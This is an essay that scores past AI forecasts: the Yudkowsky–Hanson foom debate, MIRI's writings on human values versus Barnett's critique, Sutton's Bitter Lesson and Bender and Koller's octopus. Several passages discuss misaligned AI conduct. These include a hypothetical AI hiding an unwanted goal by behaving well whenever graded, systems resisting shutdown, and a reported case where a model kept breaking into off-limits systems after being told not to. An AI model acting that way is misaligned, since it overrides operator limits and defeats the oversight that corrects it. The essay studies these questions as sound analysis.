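Yudkowsky told Ngo that reality had landed "far to the Eliezer side of Eliezer" on the line between himself and Hanson. But he and Hanson disagreed about several things, and a single line can't represent all of them. Events went further in Yudkowsky's direction than he expected on breadth, but toward Hanson's on computing power.

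### Computing power again

1a3orn gave the most weight to the verdict on computing power. Yudkowsky had estimated that a mind about as capable as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps from 1996. People usually date the start of the deep learning era to a breakthrough in 2012, when a team used graphics chips to train a much larger network than others had managed. For years afterwards, the computing used in the biggest projects doubled about every six months.

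The evidence since then is more favourable to algorithms. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, says that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in models' abilities. By Anthropic's own figures, most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) cites a clarification that this count includes the later stages of training. A reply there points out that the largest models may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

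It sounds like Yudkowsky's position, but several different claims are involved:

- Researchers could reach human-level AI without much computing power (Yudkowsky, 2008).
- AI advances when hardware becomes cheap enough for old methods to work, and new architecture deserves little of the credit (Hanson, 2011).
- Better algorithms will matter most *during* an intelligence explosion (Yudkowsky, 2013).
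- Better algorithms explain most of the recent gains at companies that already have vast amounts of hardware (Kaplan, 2026).

Kaplan's finding is not enough to defend the first claim. At a generous hundred billion operations a second, a 2008 desktop computer would need about 30 million years to perform 10^26 operations. Yudkowsky was estimating the computing power needed to run a mind, not to train one, and commenters noted in 2023 that a language model could already run on a laptop. But that model was much weaker than the best ones and could not keep learning. Yudkowsky also expected progress to come from deep mathematical insight, which left little room for training on this scale.

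The second claim looks weaker than it did in 2023. If algorithms have produced most of the recent progress, Hanson's rule describes the 2010s better than the 2020s. He still deserves partial credit because "algorithmic progress" commonly means anything that gets more out of the same computing, including better data. In Patel and Han's small experiment, data accounted for about two-thirds of the combined gain on a multiplicative scale, and much of that share is what the 2008 debate called content.

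Computing power also affects which algorithms people can find and use. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many innovations help little in small training runs and a lot in large ones. In his invented example, a technique improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at one scale and by a factor of 4 at a scale 100,000 times larger. A team in a basement might try such a technique and discard it.

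Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55, times computing for experiments to the power 0.45. With the same computers, ten times the labour makes progress about 3.5 times as fast (10^0.55 ≈ 3.5). The exponents are rough guesses, but the reasoning behind them is sound, because researchers have to run experiments to learn which ideas work. Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

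Hanson therefore still leads on computing power, but by a smaller margin than 1a3orn gave him. The third claim is conditional, and nobody has met its condition. Kaplan's figures are at most weak evidence for it.

### The claim they were really arguing about

Whether foom will happen is still an open question. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, defines recursive self-improvement as an AI designing and developing its own successor without human help, and states that "We are not there yet". AI does speed up the work, however. According to Tadepalli, METR attributed 80% of the past year's acceleration at Anthropic to AI, but the share falls below half after allowing for the extra computing the company would have bought to go with it.

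Events already count against one version of the claim. In November 2008, Hanson summarised Yudkowsky as saying that an AI would probably go from much stupider than people to much smarter in less than a week, and could be "rather invisible to the world" until then. Instead, AI improved over many years, in public, at several competing companies. It passed the best humans at Go while still far behind humans at most other things.

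A supporter can answer that the fast part starts only when AI takes over the research. In 2021 Yudkowsky said that his strong prediction applied to AI well above the level of the mathematician John von Neumann, and that he was less sure about anything lower. This position is reasonable, but it dates from thirteen years after the debate, and it means nothing that has happened so far counts against the theory. In 2008 Yudkowsky said that foom was likely "at some point". That forecast has no deadline, so it will stay open until AI either takes off or clearly surpasses people in every area without taking off.

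### Asking for forecasts in advance

In late 2021 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected fast but fairly continuous progress, tried to get Yudkowsky to commit to predictions in advance. Christiano offered to bet on any topic in AI, science or technology, and suggested test scores, investment, company values and sales of translation software. He said he kept seeing events that looked like evidence against Yudkowsky's view, but that he might be suffering from hindsight bias or be bad at working out what the view implied, and that a bet made in advance would correct for both. The same concerns apply to all the scoring above.

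Yudkowsky and Christiano found it surprisingly hard to disagree about anything specific. Yudkowsky explained that in his story, business continues as usual until the world abruptly starts to end, while in Christiano's, smooth growth continues until it ends the world smoothly. Under both stories, the best forecast for the next few years extends the current trend. Christiano replied that if they really agreed about the near future, Yudkowsky shouldn't come back in five years and say that the world had looked the way he said it would.

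Yudkowsky and Christiano did sketch some differences. Yudkowsky had the impression that romantic chatbots would earn $1 billion a year before self-driving cars were in general use. Christiano would have been "pretty surprised" if the chatbots reached that figure before self-driving cars made $10 billion. Yudkowsky thought they were only "drawing images about the future", but that this was a lot better than nothing.

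Their informal scoring had its own problems. In a later log of his conversations with Christiano, Yudkowsky noted one result in October as an "iota" of evidence for Christiano. In November he thought another result, a program called EfficientZero that learned Atari games from very little play, might flatly falsify Christiano's view of modern AI. Neither had said beforehand what such a program would show.

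The clearest bet concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Christiano gave an AI an 8% chance of reaching gold-medal standard by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records that Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points out of 42 at the 2025 Olympiad, a gold-medal score.

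Yudkowsky and Christiano both thought a gold medal unlikely, but Yudkowsky scored at least one bit better. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have scored only about 0.13 bits better at those figures. Someone who had trusted them equally should now be about two-thirds confident in Yudkowsky's way of forecasting, provided that the bet tested a general method and not just a guess about mathematics.

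Christiano also said that Yudkowsky overestimated how often trends break. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of AI ability began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist argued in November 2026 that this was mostly OpenAI speeding up, and that Anthropic's rate of progress similarly doubled late in 2025. On that account, each company sped up once, perhaps when it began large-scale training in reasoning.

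A doubling is a real break in a trend, and anyone who strictly extrapolated a straight line would have missed it. But it is well short of the jump in one of the tests Christiano proposed in 2021, which was to take ten quantities and count how many had a year with four times as much change as any year before. A reader who revisited the exchange in 2025 thought Christiano looked mildly better overall, because he had expected AI to attract large investment and revenue before it could do everything, and coding ability to rise smoothly. The reader found it hard to be sure, since Yudkowsky had mostly declined to make confident predictions.

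## What the writings on the complexity of human values predicted

For more than a decade before ChatGPT, Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI wrote about how hard it would be to give a machine human values. GPT-4, released in March 2023, gave sensible answers to moral questions and mostly did what people meant by their requests. That October, Barnett argued that this counted against MIRI's older writing, and MIRI's staff answered that he had misread it. The two sides mostly agree about what GPT-4 could do but disagree about what the old texts predicted, so the dispute is a good test of whether rereading such texts can settle what they predicted.

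### The texts

The oldest text is Yudkowsky's 2007 parable *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, about someone in a wheelchair whose mother is trapped in a burning building. The person has an Outcome Pump, a small time machine that keeps resetting time until a chosen outcome happens. It doesn't take instructions in English, so the owner shows it a photograph of the mother and sets it to favour futures in which she is far from the centre of the building. The gas main then explodes and throws her body high into the air.

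Ruling out explosions doesn't help much, because she might then fall from a window and break her neck. Each patch covers one case, so the list grows until it contains a judgment on every possible course of events. Yudkowsky concluded that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality", and that a genie is safe only if it shares all of its owner's criteria.

In his 2008 essay "Magical Categories", Eliezer Yudkowsky criticised the hope that an AI could learn what "good" means from labelled examples. He called the real problem "one of communication", because no training data people could give an AI in its "childhood" would fully define such a category.

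Bensinger's "The genie knows, but doesn't care" (2013) concerns a simple AI that improves itself into a superintelligence. Bensinger argued that its programmers' mistakes would continue to guide its behavior "long after it's become smart enough to fully understand our values". The programmers couldn't avoid this by telling the AI to adopt better values once it was smart enough, because they would have to code that instruction before the AI could understand what they meant by it.

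Both sides of the later dispute can cite Soares's 2016 paper on value learning. He wrote in the abstract that a machine able to understand its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended", and elsewhere that "Safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be no easy task".

Yudkowsky gave a talk in 2016 on why alignment is hard, with a fable about programmers who give an AI the wrong objective. Soares gave a more polished version in 2017, using the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He said that "as fictional depictions of AI go, this is pretty realistic". The first problem he identified was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cared about. He thought the critical work was to design a process that learns human values and to make sure the AI then pursues what the process has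 learned.

### Three readings

People have taken these texts to predict at least three things:

- **Understanding.** AI will not understand what people value.
- **Specification.** It will be hard to write human values down, or to extract them from people, in a form that a machine can use.
- **Motivation.** It will be hard to make an AI pursue human values, even one that understands them perfectly.

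Some critics have attributed the understanding reading to MIRI, but nobody at MIRI accepts it, and Barnett rejects it too. He thinks MIRI held the other two readings. Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger say their argument was always about motivation, and Soares has described most of the alignment problem as pointing a powerful mind "at anything at all".

### Barnett's argument

Barnett defined the specification problem as writing an explicit function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would. He thought GPT-4 was well on the way to providing one, because someone can describe an outcome to it and get back a reasonable verdict. He considered it essential that people can see the verdict, since an AI that merely understood human values might lie about them or stay silent. He expected later models that also handle images to be good enough to ask about almost any outcome.

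He also stressed that GPT-4 follows instructions as people intend them. He concluded from both facts that specification was easier than MIRI had portrayed it, and that MIRI should therefore consider alignment somewhat easier than it did before.

Barnett's argument is narrower than many of his readers thought. He explicitly denied that MIRI had expected AI not to understand human values, and he didn't claim that GPT-4 cares about maximising them. He thought the motivation problem was still unsolved and might well be the hard part.

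Yudkowsky nevertheless replied that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard to get a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. Barnett answered that he had never said otherwise. Soares also first defended himself against the claim about understanding, then thanked Barnett for clarifying and apologised for making him repeat it.

### Whether AI would understand, and when

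The record clearly supports MIRI's claim that it expected a superintelligence to understand people. In 2008, in the comments on "Magical Categories", Yudkowsky told the AI researcher Shane Legg that even an unfriendly AI, if intelligent enough, would build "highly empirically accurate" models of human moral reasoning to manipulate people. The same prediction appears in Bensinger's 2013 title and in the abstract of Soares's paper. In the 2017 version of MIRI's agenda, Soares and Fallenstein pointed out that people know what natural selection "intended" sex for and use contraceptives anyway.

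Readers have made the same mistake about other authors. Commenters on *varieties of doom* argued over whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom had said that an AI would not understand what we mean. One called the sentence offered as proof an "atrocious" choice.

People were also arguing about AI systems short of superintelligence. A commenter called gallabytes told Yudkowsky that everyone agreed a superintelligence would understand people, and that the dispute was "entirely about the things that you encounter before superintelligence". According to gallabytes, Yudkowsky had expected machines to grasp human concepts only after becoming superintelligent, or very slightly before.

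A reader of the 2007 essay later described the old worry as a paradox: an AI has to understand human values before it can care about them, but an AI capable enough to understand them is already dangerous if it doesn't care. If a model understands human values while it is still weak, developers can train it using those concepts while they can still correct it.

Asked for evidence that Yudkowsky had expected machine understanding to come late, Barnett cited a comment thread under *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, a 2010 LessWrong post. In the thread, a sceptic could imagine a machine some day understanding an English sentence, but thought a superintelligence controlling the Earth was on a completely different scale. Another commenter replied that "controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English".

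At least one participant in 2023 thought Yudkowsky wrote that line. He evidently didn't, because its author goes on to mention that "EY makes a similar point". Yudkowsky replied "Well said" and added that he would try to remember the tagline.

Yudkowsky did endorse the commenter's comparison, but it had no date. The commenter had also observed that computers went from making legal chess moves to beating grandmasters in a few decades, and doubted that going from English to controlling the Earth would take as long. A defender pointed out in 2023 that this forecast could still come true. That is correct, but Yudkowsky didn't single out the forecast for praise. If English and world control were only modestly far apart in difficulty, we would expect AI to achieve both within the same few years. Chatbots have been fluent since 2022 at the latest, and four years later no AI controls the Earth. So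 far, events have fit the sceptic's view that the two are on very different scales of difficulty better, though a superintelligence within the next few years would reverse that.

People disagreed about the tagline even in the original thread. One objected that an earlier generation would have said the same about playing good chess. Another replied that "understanding" implies a much deeper model than "playing" does. A supporter of the tagline might use this distinction to argue that chatbots don't really understand sentences, and the distinction at least dates from the original discussion. That argument was easier to believe in 2022 than it is today, when language models prove famous theorems.

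Bensinger conceded that such language ability had come earlier than he and Yudkowsky expected. He called it an update to "some of our models of AI", but denied that it made alignment look easier. He argued that this would follow only if MIRI had once believed that poor language ability was a big part of what made alignment hard. If it had, he said, it should be easy to find someone at MIRI saying so in the past twenty years.

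This is an argument from silence, but a fairly good one, because MIRI had many occasions to mention such a belief. Bensinger also noted that MIRI took care to explain in the first version of its agenda, in 2014, that bad language skills weren't the problem. But Yudkowsky's 2008 remark that the real problem was "one of communication" comes close to saying that an AI might fail to care about goodness because nobody could tell it in time what goodness was. A defender of the essay pointed to the words "during its childhood", and took Yudkowsky to mean that the AI has to grasp the concept while people can still shape its goals. That interpretation seems right, but it makes the remark a claim about timing, and early language models are evidence against that claim.

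### Writing values down and learning them

The specification reading should separate writing values by hand from learning them, because MIRI treated the two very differently. In the 2017 agenda, Soares and Fallenstein called it "implausible if not impossible" to write out people's full intentions in code, even for simple tasks. They compared this to recognising cats in photographs, which nobody can program a rule to do but a system can learn from examples. They thought people could build agents that learn values in the same way.

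The claim that human values can't be written out by hand has held up, since nobody entered GPT-4's moral judgments one at a time. It deserves some credit for being made in 2007, when serious people such as Hanson still admired hand-built databases of knowledge. By 2017, software had learned to recognise cats, and few researchers would have disagreed with the claim.

The main dispute is over whether learning would be hard. Soares's "no easy task" referred only to "safely" extracting preferences from a model of a human. Yudkowsky was more pessimistic in "Magical Categories". He mockingly asked why nobody simply trained a neural network on winning and losing games of chess, and answered that people in the 1950s had wrongly believed AI might be that simple. A commenter in the later debate pointed out that this had aged badly, because DeepMind had trained a network on human games of Go and then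 on games against itself. Without any search, the network won 85% of its games against a program that played at a strong amateur level. Learning from examples went further than Yudkowsky expected, both for board games and for moral words.

Some of his predictions were less pessimistic, though. In the same 2008 exchange with Legg, he said that an AI could get most of the information it needed about morality by looking at humans. The remaining problem would be to work out, from what people think now, what they would think if they knew more and had reflected for longer. He expected programmers to be able to solve it.

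Bensinger said in 2023 that MIRI had never considered the kind of function Barnett had in mind an important part of the alignment problem. Barnett replied with a page from Arbital, a site that hosted much of Yudkowsky's writing on alignment. The page, which Barnett assumed Yudkowsky wrote, calls for a function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns our true values in full. According to the page, such a function, together with a superintelligence's ability to work out the facts, "probably solves the whole problem". This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the function was never important, unless the difficulty lay entirely in making it do much better than an ordinary person, an exception Barnett himself granted.

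A function that scores plans may be reliable enough to consult but far too unreliable to maximise. Suppose it judges 99.9% of plans correctly. Someone who asks about a random plan will get a wrong answer one time in a thousand. But a machine that searches a million plans for the highest score will cover about a thousand misjudged ones, and if even one harmful plan scores above all the good ones, the machine will pick it every time.

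Soares made a similar objection. He agreed that careful people can single out concepts worth optimising for, if they are allowed to do it indirectly, but said the result is "not in the right format for hooking up to a superintelligent optimization process". Barnett suspected that this raised the standard after the fact. He pointed out that Yudkowsky's 2007 essay spoke of describing "all the judgments you would make", which sounds like an ordinary person's values. The essay supports both of them. The values are the wisher's own, but even in 2007 they had to be robust enough to cover plans nobody would think of, because Yudkowsky said that a more intelligent genie would find such plans.

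Barnett asked Soares for something that people could do but models would still be unable to do by, say, 2028. Soares proposed training a model only on text from before 1990, or on text with everything written by the AI safety community removed, and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He didn't expect the next generation of models to come up with the indirect answers that Yudkowsky and others had proposed, such as having the machine work out what people would want if they knew more. Soares called this only a tangential test, but it is the clearest explicit forecast in the exchange. Models trained only on text from before a cutoff date are still too weak for the test.

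Another objection was that a chatbot's judgment doesn't help even if it is good. One commenter summarised Barnett's position as saying that a very short program can now point to human values by calling GPT and asking. A defender of MIRI answered that "dial a random phone number and ask" is a short program too, and nobody thinks it solves anything. Others called this a bad analogy because a stranger on the phone is slower than the machine and doesn't know the context, whereas a language model can be part of the machine and follow its reasoning at every step. This seems a fair objection to the analogy, but it leaves open whether the larger system would act on the model's advice.

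Soares's claim about the cauldron was conditional on the system's program. He asked why a generally intelligent system "executing the above program" would flood the room, and that program maximises a single score for a full cauldron. Bensinger, who worked on the write-ups, said the example was meant to expose a gap in theory. Filling a bucket sounds easy, but nobody could write a simple formal description of an agent that does it and then stops. He said he and his colleagues would have used the example even if neural networks had been filling buckets in 2016.

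That last remark is about a hypothetical, so it is weak evidence. The qualifications he quotes from the talk are better evidence. Soares referred to systems "smart enough to recognize" that being shut down would lower their score. A critic replied that GPT-4 is roughly a general AI, knows what shutdown is, and does everyday tasks without trying to take over the world. But nobody built GPT-4 to maximise a score for filling a cauldron, so Soares's conditional claim doesn't apply to it. His phrase "pretty realistic" does suggest that he expected people to build general AI roughly that way, and that expectation looks wrong.

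### Making a machine care

MIRI's texts support the motivation reading better than any other, and from 2013 onward they support it almost everywhere. The disagreement is about whether current models are evidence against it.

Bensinger's main argument for expecting trouble is that reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs but not when it has the wrong preferences. A system that reasons badly about psychology will probably reason badly about chemistry too, and its failures will reveal the problem, but a system with odd goals can be excellent at both. In his example, an AI that wants to calculate digits of pi might conclude that behaving as its programmers hope is the best way to achieve that goal. Training would then exert no pressure to remove the unwanted goal.

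1a3orn, who scored the Hanson debate, objected that developers decide what bites back. If half of the training examples reward doing the right thing, then wrong behaviour costs the system as much as a false belief does. The feedback also gets finer as training goes on, so a model that has learned not to lie can go on to learn the exceptions. This is a strong reply about behaviour that developers can observe and grade. It is weaker against Bensinger's AI with the hidden goal, which by assumption behaves perfectly whenever anyone is grading. (1a3orn anticipated that MIRI would say the method works only for fairly stupid systems.)

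Another commenter asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 merely predicts human preferences and doesn't have them, and what the world would look like if that claim were false. People who rely on the distinction should be able to answer this, and they have given several different answers. One said that only a system at least roughly as capable and purposeful as a person could have real preferences. A reader sympathetic to MIRI said instead that current models do care about people's preferences, but that the problem had always been to make *powerful* AIs care *robustly*. This reader would be impressed by models that nobody could talk out of their guardrails, even without extra filters on their inputs or outputs.

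In 2024 Barnett asked Yudkowsky whether either of two possible observations would contradict his theory. One was a model that matches a very able person at long computer tasks, can pursue goals over several months, follows instructions as intended, and lets people modify it or switch it off. The other was an economy in which AI does much of the work, including research, and has produced technology advanced enough to make strawberries identical down to the cell, with everyone still alive. These are good tests because Barnett stated them before anyone knew the results.

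The models of late 2026 have much of the ability that the first test requires, though it isn't clear that they can pursue a goal coherently for months. Their obedience is imperfect. The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed this year at first looked like a specification problem, because the instructions left out which systems were off limits, much as the wheelchair user forgot to mention keeping the mother alive. If that were the only problem, supplying the missing information should have fixed the behaviour. It helped a great deal with Claude Opus 4.7, but Claude Mythos 5 mostly continued even with that information.

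This is some evidence for the motivation reading, since a model that carries on after being told more isn't just missing information. The cases also show that training in good behaviour, which made these models considerate in ordinary conversation, did not fully carry over to an unusual setting. However, further alignment training reduced the faults, and Anthropic found no sign that the models were pursuing goals of their own. MIRI's strongest claims concern much more capable systems, so the question remains open.

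### What the authors said later

In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a note to the top of the 2007 essay. He objected that people were misrepresenting the essay as proof that he or MIRI had thought it would be very difficult to get superintelligences to understand or predict human values. He pointed out that the example is about the complexity of human values, not about an AI. That complexity affects how much has to go into what a superintelligence *wants*.

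Under the ranking of evidence used for Dreyfus, a note written seventeen years later carries little weight unless it points to support in the original text, as this one does. The Outcome Pump has no mind and doesn't take instructions in English, so the parable can't be about a machine that misunderstands people, and Yudkowsky did write in 2007 that a safe genie must share the wisher's values. The note's claim that the essay isn't about AI is a slight stretch, since he also wrote about genies of greater and lesser intelligence. But the note is right that the parable isn't about misunderstanding. This doesn't answer Barnett, who had already rejected the misunderstanding reading.

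Yudkowsky explained further in a comment the same year. He meant the essay to show that some amount of information has to get into a system's preferences, perhaps tens of thousands of bits (he used 13,333 as an example), where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. He added that the essay doesn't address how difficult this would be, and doesn't rule out people simply entering 13,333 answers by hand.

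If so, the essay by itself predicted almost nothing that GPT-4 could contradict. The number of answers people have to supply depends on what the machine already contains. Suppose a trained model has a million concepts, and one of them is what people would want. Picking out that concept takes about 20 yes-or-no answers, since 2^20 is roughly a million. This is the best argument that language models have changed the problem. It fails if the right concept isn't among the million, or if training selects a similar one instead, such as what people will *approve* of.

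Barnett also restated his position, about a year after his original post. He regretted his careless wording and now described his target as a common belief on LessWrong around 2015, that people would give an AI a fixed goal and the AI would follow it rigidly to a disastrous extreme. Language models, he said, generally don't do this. The restatement is clearer than the original, but it is a different claim. It concerns a whole community instead of MIRI, and how models carry out instructions more than whether anyone could specify a function. Barnett acknowledged that the two weren't identical. He supplied no quotations for the new version, so it would need its own search of the record, and it shouldn't be used to decide what he had argued in 2023. (He also edited the 2023 post, which now opens with a warning against the commonest misreading.)

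Barnett had also said that the parable portrays an "outer alignment" problem. Yudkowsky rejected this as an anachronism, because somebody else invented the term years after the essay. Barnett answered that he meant it only as a label for a problem the essay plainly portrays. Using the term this way is legitimate as long as nobody then scores Yudkowsky on everything the later theory implies.

Yudkowsky and Soares restated their case in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. As critics summarise it, AI trained by anything like present methods will end up with preferences very different from ours, and once it is more powerful than people it will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. This summary gives the motivation reading and its conditions, but doesn't mention the difficulty of specifying values. The critics complain that the book offers no theory that data could falsify.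 We can't infer from the book's emphasis in 2025 that specification was unimportant to MIRI in 2017, when Soares counted a process for learning values as half of the critical work.

The table splits the readings where their parts had different outcomes, and includes the conditional claim about the cauldron.

| Reading | Support in the record | Forecast implied | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
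| AI won't understand human values | None from MIRI, which wrote the opposite from 2008 on | Even very capable AI will misjudge what people want | False, but MIRI never predicted it |
| Understanding will come late | Moderate: "Magical Categories" and the tagline Yudkowsky praised | Machines will grasp ordinary language only shortly before superintelligence | Counts against Yudkowsky so far |
| Nobody can write values down by hand | Strong | Usable values will have to come from learning | Correct, though widely shared by 2017 |
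| Learning or extracting values will be hard | Fairly strong: 2008, 2016 and 2017 | Learned judgments will fall well short of an ordinary person's | Wrong for everyday cases; open for a function that is safe to maximise |
| A general AI that maximises a simple score will go to extremes | Strong: the cauldron talk | Harmful overreach, if anyone builds such a system | Void, since leading models aren't built that way |
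| It will be hard to make AI pursue human values | Strong throughout, especially from 2013 | Powerful AI won't reliably share our goals by default | Open: models mostly do as people intend, with serious lapses |

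## Weighing later claims of vindication

Barnett said that GPT-4 counted against MIRI's old writing, and MIRI's staff said that it didn't. Both were making a vindication claim, a later statement by an author, supporter or critic that events have proved a text or its opponents right. Few readers have time to reconstruct the whole record behind every such claim, but five questions catch most of the mistakes:

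1. Is the claim in the text? Someone should be able to point to a passage in the original version, and to show that the author drew the relevant consequence at the time.
2. On which reading did it come true? If people at the time also held a reading on which it failed, the claim needs both.
3. Did rivals expect the same thing? Luu, in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, describes a change at Google that an engineer had correctly predicted, but which was going to happen whoever ran the search division. A success like that is no evidence for a theory about who ran it.
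4. What did the author say that failed? For a critic's list of failures, the question is what the author got right.
5. Who chose the examples, and did they know the results? Miessler, in *Everything I've Said About AI Since 2016*, warns readers that he is grading his own work and picked the predictions himself, and that both inflate his score however honest he tries to be.

### How experts defend failed forecasts

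The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from political experts for about two decades and described the results in a 2005 book. For some events, he also asked the experts beforehand how likely the outcome would be if their own view was right, and how likely it would be if a rival view was right. Their answers determine how far each expert should change their mind afterwards. Experts whose forecasts failed changed their minds much less than their answers required. They were also more willing than successful experts to accept arguments that excuse a failure, such as "I was almost right", "it hasn't happened yet" and "the conditions changed", though each of these is sometimes true.

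A forecaster can legitimately claim to have been almost right if there is independent evidence of a near miss. In 1995 Quebec's voters rejected independence by 50.6% to 49.4%, so anyone who had predicted the break-up of Canada could fairly say that it nearly began. By the same evidence, anyone who had predicted that Canada would stay together was nearly wrong. Tetlock found that experts whose forecasts had come true seldom conceded that they had nearly been wrong.

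Defenders of a theory can legitimately answer "not yet" if the text gave no deadline or the deadline hasn't passed, but the wait still counts against the theory. Suppose the theory gives an event a 50% chance of happening within ten years, and its rival gives it 10%. Someone who began equally confident in both should be only about 36% confident in the theory if ten years pass without the event.

Changed conditions excuse a failed forecast only if, before the outcome, the author had stated the condition in question or the argument plainly needed it. There must also be evidence, other than the failed forecast itself, that the condition was not met.

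An exchange in the comments on *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (Jotto999, 2022) includes a fair defence of an earlier forecast. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, guessed in May 2022 that teams of about ten people would continue to push AI forward. Ten months later OpenAI released GPT-4, and another commenter counted 290 names on its list of contributors. Habryka called this "definitely counterevidence", but added that he had also expected huge teams to go on contributing. He had written in 2022 that a few large teams were making most of the leading progress, so he did not invent this defence afterwards. He also said that he had become less confident in small teams. His new view, that small groups would be less than a year behind the leaders, is a separate forecast made in 2023.

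### Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson"

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that in 70 years of AI research, general methods that use growing computing power had beaten methods that build in human knowledge. Many readers think that language models have since confirmed this. Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026*, for instance, explains the scaling Sutton described as making models larger and training them on more data with more computing power.

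Sutton's examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He didn't mention large language models, although OpenAI had announced GPT-2 a month earlier. He described a general pattern: researchers build in knowledge, it helps for a while, progress levels off, and a breakthrough comes from scaling up search and learning. Anyone who accepted the pattern in March 2019 should have expected it to continue in fields where hand-built knowledge was still common. The essay therefore implies a forecast, but it covers language only as one field among many.

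Whether language models vindicate Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" depends on how the essay is read. If it predicts that methods that can absorb more computing power will win, language models are a great success for it. But the end of the essay asks for agents that can "discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered". Language models fit that description less well, because they are trained on a large share of everything people have written and so contain a great deal of what we have discovered.

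Sutton himself does not treat language models as a clear vindication of his essay. In the September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told him that people had used the essay to justify scaling up these models. Sutton called it "an interesting question" whether they were a case of the bitter lesson at all. He said they use massive computation but are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be "another instance of the bitter lesson".

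That last remark makes the lesson hard to refute. If language models keep outperforming other approaches, supporters can say that computation beat hand-built knowledge, and if something else replaces them, Sutton can say that experience beat human text. Since both outcomes can be read as support for the essay, neither should earn it credit. To test the second reading, someone would have to say in advance what would count against it, such as a system that starts from human text and stays ahead of every system that doesn't.

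When Patel asked Sutton about the biggest surprises of his career, Sutton listed the success of neural networks at language first. He said it "wasn't expected" because language had seemed different. He was speaking in hindsight, but admitting surprise goes against his interest, and nothing in the essay contradicts him. He did claim credit for the wider point that simple general methods had won, and said he had always been rooting for them.

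The 2019 replies to Sutton show what his rivals expected. Within a week the roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *A Better Lesson*, objected that the successes Sutton admired still depended on human ingenuity. For example, people had designed image-recognition networks to recognise an object anywhere in the picture. Brooks also argued that collecting and labelling enormous training sets was just another way of building in knowledge. A newsletter from that spring, Dynamically Typed's *A Turing Award for deep learning, and a bitter lesson*, quotes a similar reply by Shimon Whiteson of Oxford. Whiteson saw the history of AI as one of successfully incorporating human knowledge, by trying many things and discarding the 99% that fail. The newsletter's author mostly sided with Brooks.

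Bailey (2019), in *The Wrong Classroom*, objected instead that researchers had chosen chess as a test because they assumed a machine would have to think like a person to win, and had then mistaken winning for the goal. Bailey suspected that a machine could pass any well-defined test without intelligence. If so, settling her dispute with Sutton would require evidence other than benchmark results.

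Brooks's objection about training data has held up well. By his standard, language models contain more human knowledge than any earlier system, and Sutton said almost the same in 2025. *Reflections On The Bitter Lesson* (2020) also identifies a difficulty with Sutton's account. It points out that older kinds of network did far worse than transformers at language even with much more computing power and data, so somebody had to invent a structure that could use that power and data.

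But Brooks also made a forecast that failed. He thought that the rising cost of training was "not a sustainable model for getting further", and cited reports that the time for a chip's computing power to double was growing from one year to twenty. He was right that universities would be unable to afford the largest models, but companies paid for them and made a great deal more progress.

Sutton therefore deserves credit for predicting the direction of progress, which informed people disputed in 2019, but much less for predicting language models in particular. His admirers and Brooks's can both cite the same systems as vindication because the two men disagreed mainly about what counts as building knowledge into a system.

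### Bender and Koller's octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argued that a system trained only on the form of language (the words and their order) can't learn what the words mean. In their thought experiment, two people on separate desert islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable and learns which words tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the islanders.

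The octopus does well at small talk. Then the remaining islander invents a coconut catapult, sends detailed instructions for building one, and asks how it went and what could be improved. Later she asks how to use some sticks to fend off a bear. Bender and Koller held that the octopus would fail because it doesn't know what words like "rope" and "coconut" refer to.

As with Searle's Chinese Room, no observable event could contradict the main thesis, because a supporter can say that any good answer shows skill with form but no grasp of meaning. *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the dispute from the same year, calls the scenarios "illustrative, not diagnostic". On that reading, a chatbot that designs a good catapult doesn't refute the thesis.

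Bender and Koller went further in an appendix, however. They gave GPT-2 the bear emergency and the words "Three plus five equals", and its answers were useless. They wrote that the arithmetic problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM" (language model). This is a definite claim about future systems, and it failed almost at once. OpenAI reported in May 2020, before Bender and Koller had presented their paper at the conference, that GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers.

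Bender and Koller's defenders have a better argument about later systems. The original paper limits its claim to "pure" language models, meaning those trained only to predict text. Many of today's models also learn from images and from people's ratings of their answers, so the claim doesn't cover them. But GPT-3 in 2020 had learned only from text, so this defence doesn't work for the claim about arithmetic.

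GPT-3's training data probably included "three plus five equals eight", whereas the octopus had only the islanders' chatter. A supporter could reasonably make an exception on those grounds, but Bender and Koller didn't make one when they wrote "any pure LM".

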